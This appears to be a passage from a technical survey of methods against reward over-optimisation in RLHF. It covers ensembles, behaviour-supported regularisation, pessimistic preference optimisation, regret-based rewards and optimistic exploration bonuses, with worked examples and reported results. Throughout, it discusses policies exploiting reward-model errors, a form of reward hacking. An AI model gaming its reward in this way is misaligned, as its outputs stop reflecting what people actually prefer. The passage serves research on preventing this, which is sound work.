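If A and B are equally likely under the reference policy, A is 1.8 times as likely as B under the cautious policy, and B is five times as likely as A under the optimistic policy. A remains more likely under the cautious policy for any β below about 2.2. Above that, the deduction is too small to cancel B's higher mean.

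Wang and colleagues prove that only the mean matters for maximising the expected reward, so neither sign follows from that goal. The minus sign comes from guarding against an opponent, and the plus sign from defining success by an exponential of the reward. Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the KL penalty, which avoids tuning another setting, but they note that the two could differ. They derive the formula but do not test it in training.

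### Reward-model ensembles

The most common source of a distribution is an *ensemble*, several reward models trained separately to score the same answers. The three standard ways to combine the scores are taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that the cautious formula approaches the average for very large β and the lowest score for very small β. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

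Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −1. The average is 1.4.

| β | Exact cautious reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.80 |

In the last row, subtracting the variance gives a value below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this rule as the default because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores when β is small. But the variance is also hard to estimate. With five models, the estimate is typically off by 71% of the true variance.

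Disagreement also cannot reveal an error that all the models share, such as a bias inherited from the same pretrained network.

### The lowest value for unsupported tokens

An alternative is to lower an answer's value if it doesn't resemble the data, without measuring how uncertain the score is. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in the answers people compared. A token is *unsupported* if its predicted probability after the preceding text is zero, and an answer is unsupported if it contains such a token.

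Dai and colleagues tested how often their reward model agreed with a stronger one used in place of human raters. The two agreed in 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. The share of unsupported answers grew as training continued.

Their method, *behaviour-supported policy optimisation* (BSPO), changes the target for the value of each token:

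Q(s, a) = the usual target if the token is supported, and r_min/(1 − γ) otherwise

Unsupported tokens are given the lowest possible return, the same default value that keeps a tabular system away from state-action pairs missing from a fixed dataset. This default does not change the values of supported tokens once the policy uses only those, whereas a KL penalty penalises every departure from the reference policy. Dai and colleagues prove that their method reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. A language model gives every token some probability, so in practice a token has to exceed a small probability cut-off, rather than zero, to count as supported.

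The experiments used reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. With BSPO, the score from the stronger model kept rising throughout training for all three, while most of the other methods, including ensembles, overoptimised. BSPO also moved the policy further from its starting point than the KL penalty could without lowering that score.

The method doesn't help if the reward model is wrong about supported answers, as it was in about a quarter of comparisons. Unfamiliar prompts are also a problem, because they may have no supported answers.

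Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure unfamiliarity inside the reward model. They train it to discard information that does not help predict people's choices, then compare each answer's internal representation z with those of the starting model's answers. If these have mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

(z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)

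Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model lay far from the rest. Training therefore penalises answers for this distance. The penalty is meant to leave the model freer to change its wording than a token-by-token KL penalty does.

### Pessimistic preference optimisation

DPO also needs protection, because it can raise the probability of answers that nobody compared. *Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation* (PEPO), the method of Barla and colleagues, divides the comparisons into L parts and trains one language model on each. Leaving out a correction for each model's scale, the combined policy is

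π(y | x) ∝ min over the L models of π_ℓ(y | x)

An answer is likely only if every model finds it likely. For example, with two models and three answers:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Lowest, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.11 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.350 | 0.22 |

Averaging slightly favours the third answer, on which the models disagree. Taking the lowest probability favours the first, on which they nearly agree.

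The system can sample from the combined policy without adding up the lowest probabilities of every possible text, which would be impossible. It draws an answer from model 1 and keeps it with a probability equal to the answer's lowest probability divided by the probability model 1 gives it. In the example, it always keeps the first and third answers, and keeps the second one time in 12. It accepts 45% of draws overall, and sampling takes longer when the models disagree more.

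Barla and colleagues prove that, for a finite table of prompts and answers, PEPO can perform comparably to any policy whose answers the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover the answers of every policy. Unlike earlier pessimistic versions of DPO, PEPO does not require the probabilities with which the compared answers were written. Developers often lack these probabilities because the answers came from another company's model.

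In tests on a standard set of instructions, ordinary DPO improved for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then became clearly worse. The epoch with the best validation loss did not produce the best model. With two or three models, PEPO's results levelled off without falling. The table shows how often each method's answers, at its best epoch, beat the starting model's. χ²PO penalises departures from the reference policy more strongly than the KL penalty does, and SFT+DPO adds imitation training.

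| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These experiments applied the rule token by token, which is faster but isn't covered by the theorem. Dividing the comparisons among too many models left each with fewer to learn from, which also made the results worse on two of the starting models.

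### Too much caution

Wang and colleagues compared several safeguards under the same conditions, and most did worse than using none. They trained a small Qwen model against one reward model and measured its improvement with another, which agreed with the first on 85.7% of comparisons. None of the methods used a KL penalty.

| Method | Highest improvement according to the outside model |
|---|---|
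| PPO | 1.20 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 |
| BSPO | 0.96 |
| Information-theoretic reward model | 0.87 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |

The table shows each method at its peak, which a developer can find only with a trustworthy outside judge. A safeguard with a lower peak may still be preferable if it prevents a later decline. The benchmark also uses different models and data from Dai and colleagues' experiments, so it doesn't refute their finding that BSPO did best.

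The last two methods assume that the scores may be wrong by a total of δ. The worst-case reward method maximises the policy's guaranteed reward. Wang and colleagues' own method minimises the worst-case *regret*, the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same errors. Suppose three answers score 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ = 1. The worst-case reward method gives the first two answers probabilities of 50% each, even though the first scores higher. The regret method gives them 60% and 40%. If the ranking is right and only the size of the scores is wrong, the regret method always does at least as well as the worst-case reward method.

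### Asking for ratings where they are missing

New ratings can replace guessed scores with evidence. Developers can train the model on the current scores, have people compare its latest answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and repeat.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update part of the reward model at every training step without asking anyone to rate more answers. They give it the language model's internal states and train it to keep the highest-scoring answer in each group above the lowest-scoring one. This raised win rates on a dialogue benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. But the labels for this training come from the reward model's own scores, so they cannot show when it has ranked two answers the wrong way round.

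When people compare new answers, those answers usually come from the current policy, so an excellent answer that the policy almost never writes will go unrated. *Optimistic exploration* raises the scores of answers whose scores are uncertain so that people see them sooner, much as high starting values lead a tabular learner to try new actions.

Several methods did this by adding a bonus to the reward model's training. The bonus favours reward functions r under which the best achievable penalised objective is high:

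bonus(r) = max over π of { E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

An exploratory bonus is meant to make the reward model give high scores to unrated answers. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this does not work with the usual KL penalty, because training can produce the same set of policies with or without the bonus.

The reason is that the maximisation gives a bonus of β log E[exp(r/β)], where the average is over answers drawn from the reference policy. Adding the same positive constant to every answer's score raises this bonus without changing the predicted human choices or the resulting policy. The optimistic effective reward has a similar formula, but it averages over possible rewards for a single answer, so it rises with uncertainty about that answer's reward.

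With some other measures of divergence, the bonus pushes in the wrong direction. For the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two policies, the push towards an answer is proportional to π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x). Suppose two answers each currently have a probability of 1%, and the reference policy gave one of them 10% and the other 0.1%. The push towards the first is then 100 times as strong, although people are less likely to have rated the second.

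Li and colleagues count a bonus as optimistic only if it pushes harder towards answers that earlier policies rarely produced. Their General Exploratory Bonus does this by adjusting the reward according to the reference policy's probabilities. In their experiments, it generally led to better models than sampling without a bonus, and the policy produced more answers that were unlikely under the reference policy.

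A low reference probability is only a rough sign of the reward model's uncertainty. A garbled sentence is very unlikely under the reference policy, but people would predictably reject it, so having them compare it with other answers would do little to improve the reward model. Disagreement within an ensemble is a more direct sign, but it requires training and running several reward models.

### When to add and when to subtract

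Suppose the estimates for answers A and B above are correct and people are about to compare answers. B has a 37% chance of being worse than A. If the ratings reveal both true rewards and the system then uses the better answer, its expected reward is about 1.9, compared with 1.5 for always using B and 1 for always using A. Adding a bonus for uncertainty makes sense here because people will rate B, and if it turns out to be bad, they will have wasted one comparison.

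Even if no more ratings are coming, B has the higher expected reward, provided its estimate is right. The reason to subtract is that choosing the highest of many scores favours overestimates, as it does in offline Q-learning. Consider 100 worthless answers whose scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest of these scores averages 3.8. At β = 1, the cautious formula subtracts 1.125, which leaves this answer well ahead of the tested answer A. A would come first only if β were below about 0.4. The right deduction therefore depends on the number of answers searched, which the formula omits.

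A developer can use an optimistic policy to choose answers for annotators and, in the same project, a cautious one to train the model that users will get. The optimistic policy's mistakes are harmless as long as its output is text that only annotators read. But if an answer is a command that an agent carries out before anyone has rated it, carrying it out can do the damage that the rating was meant to prevent.
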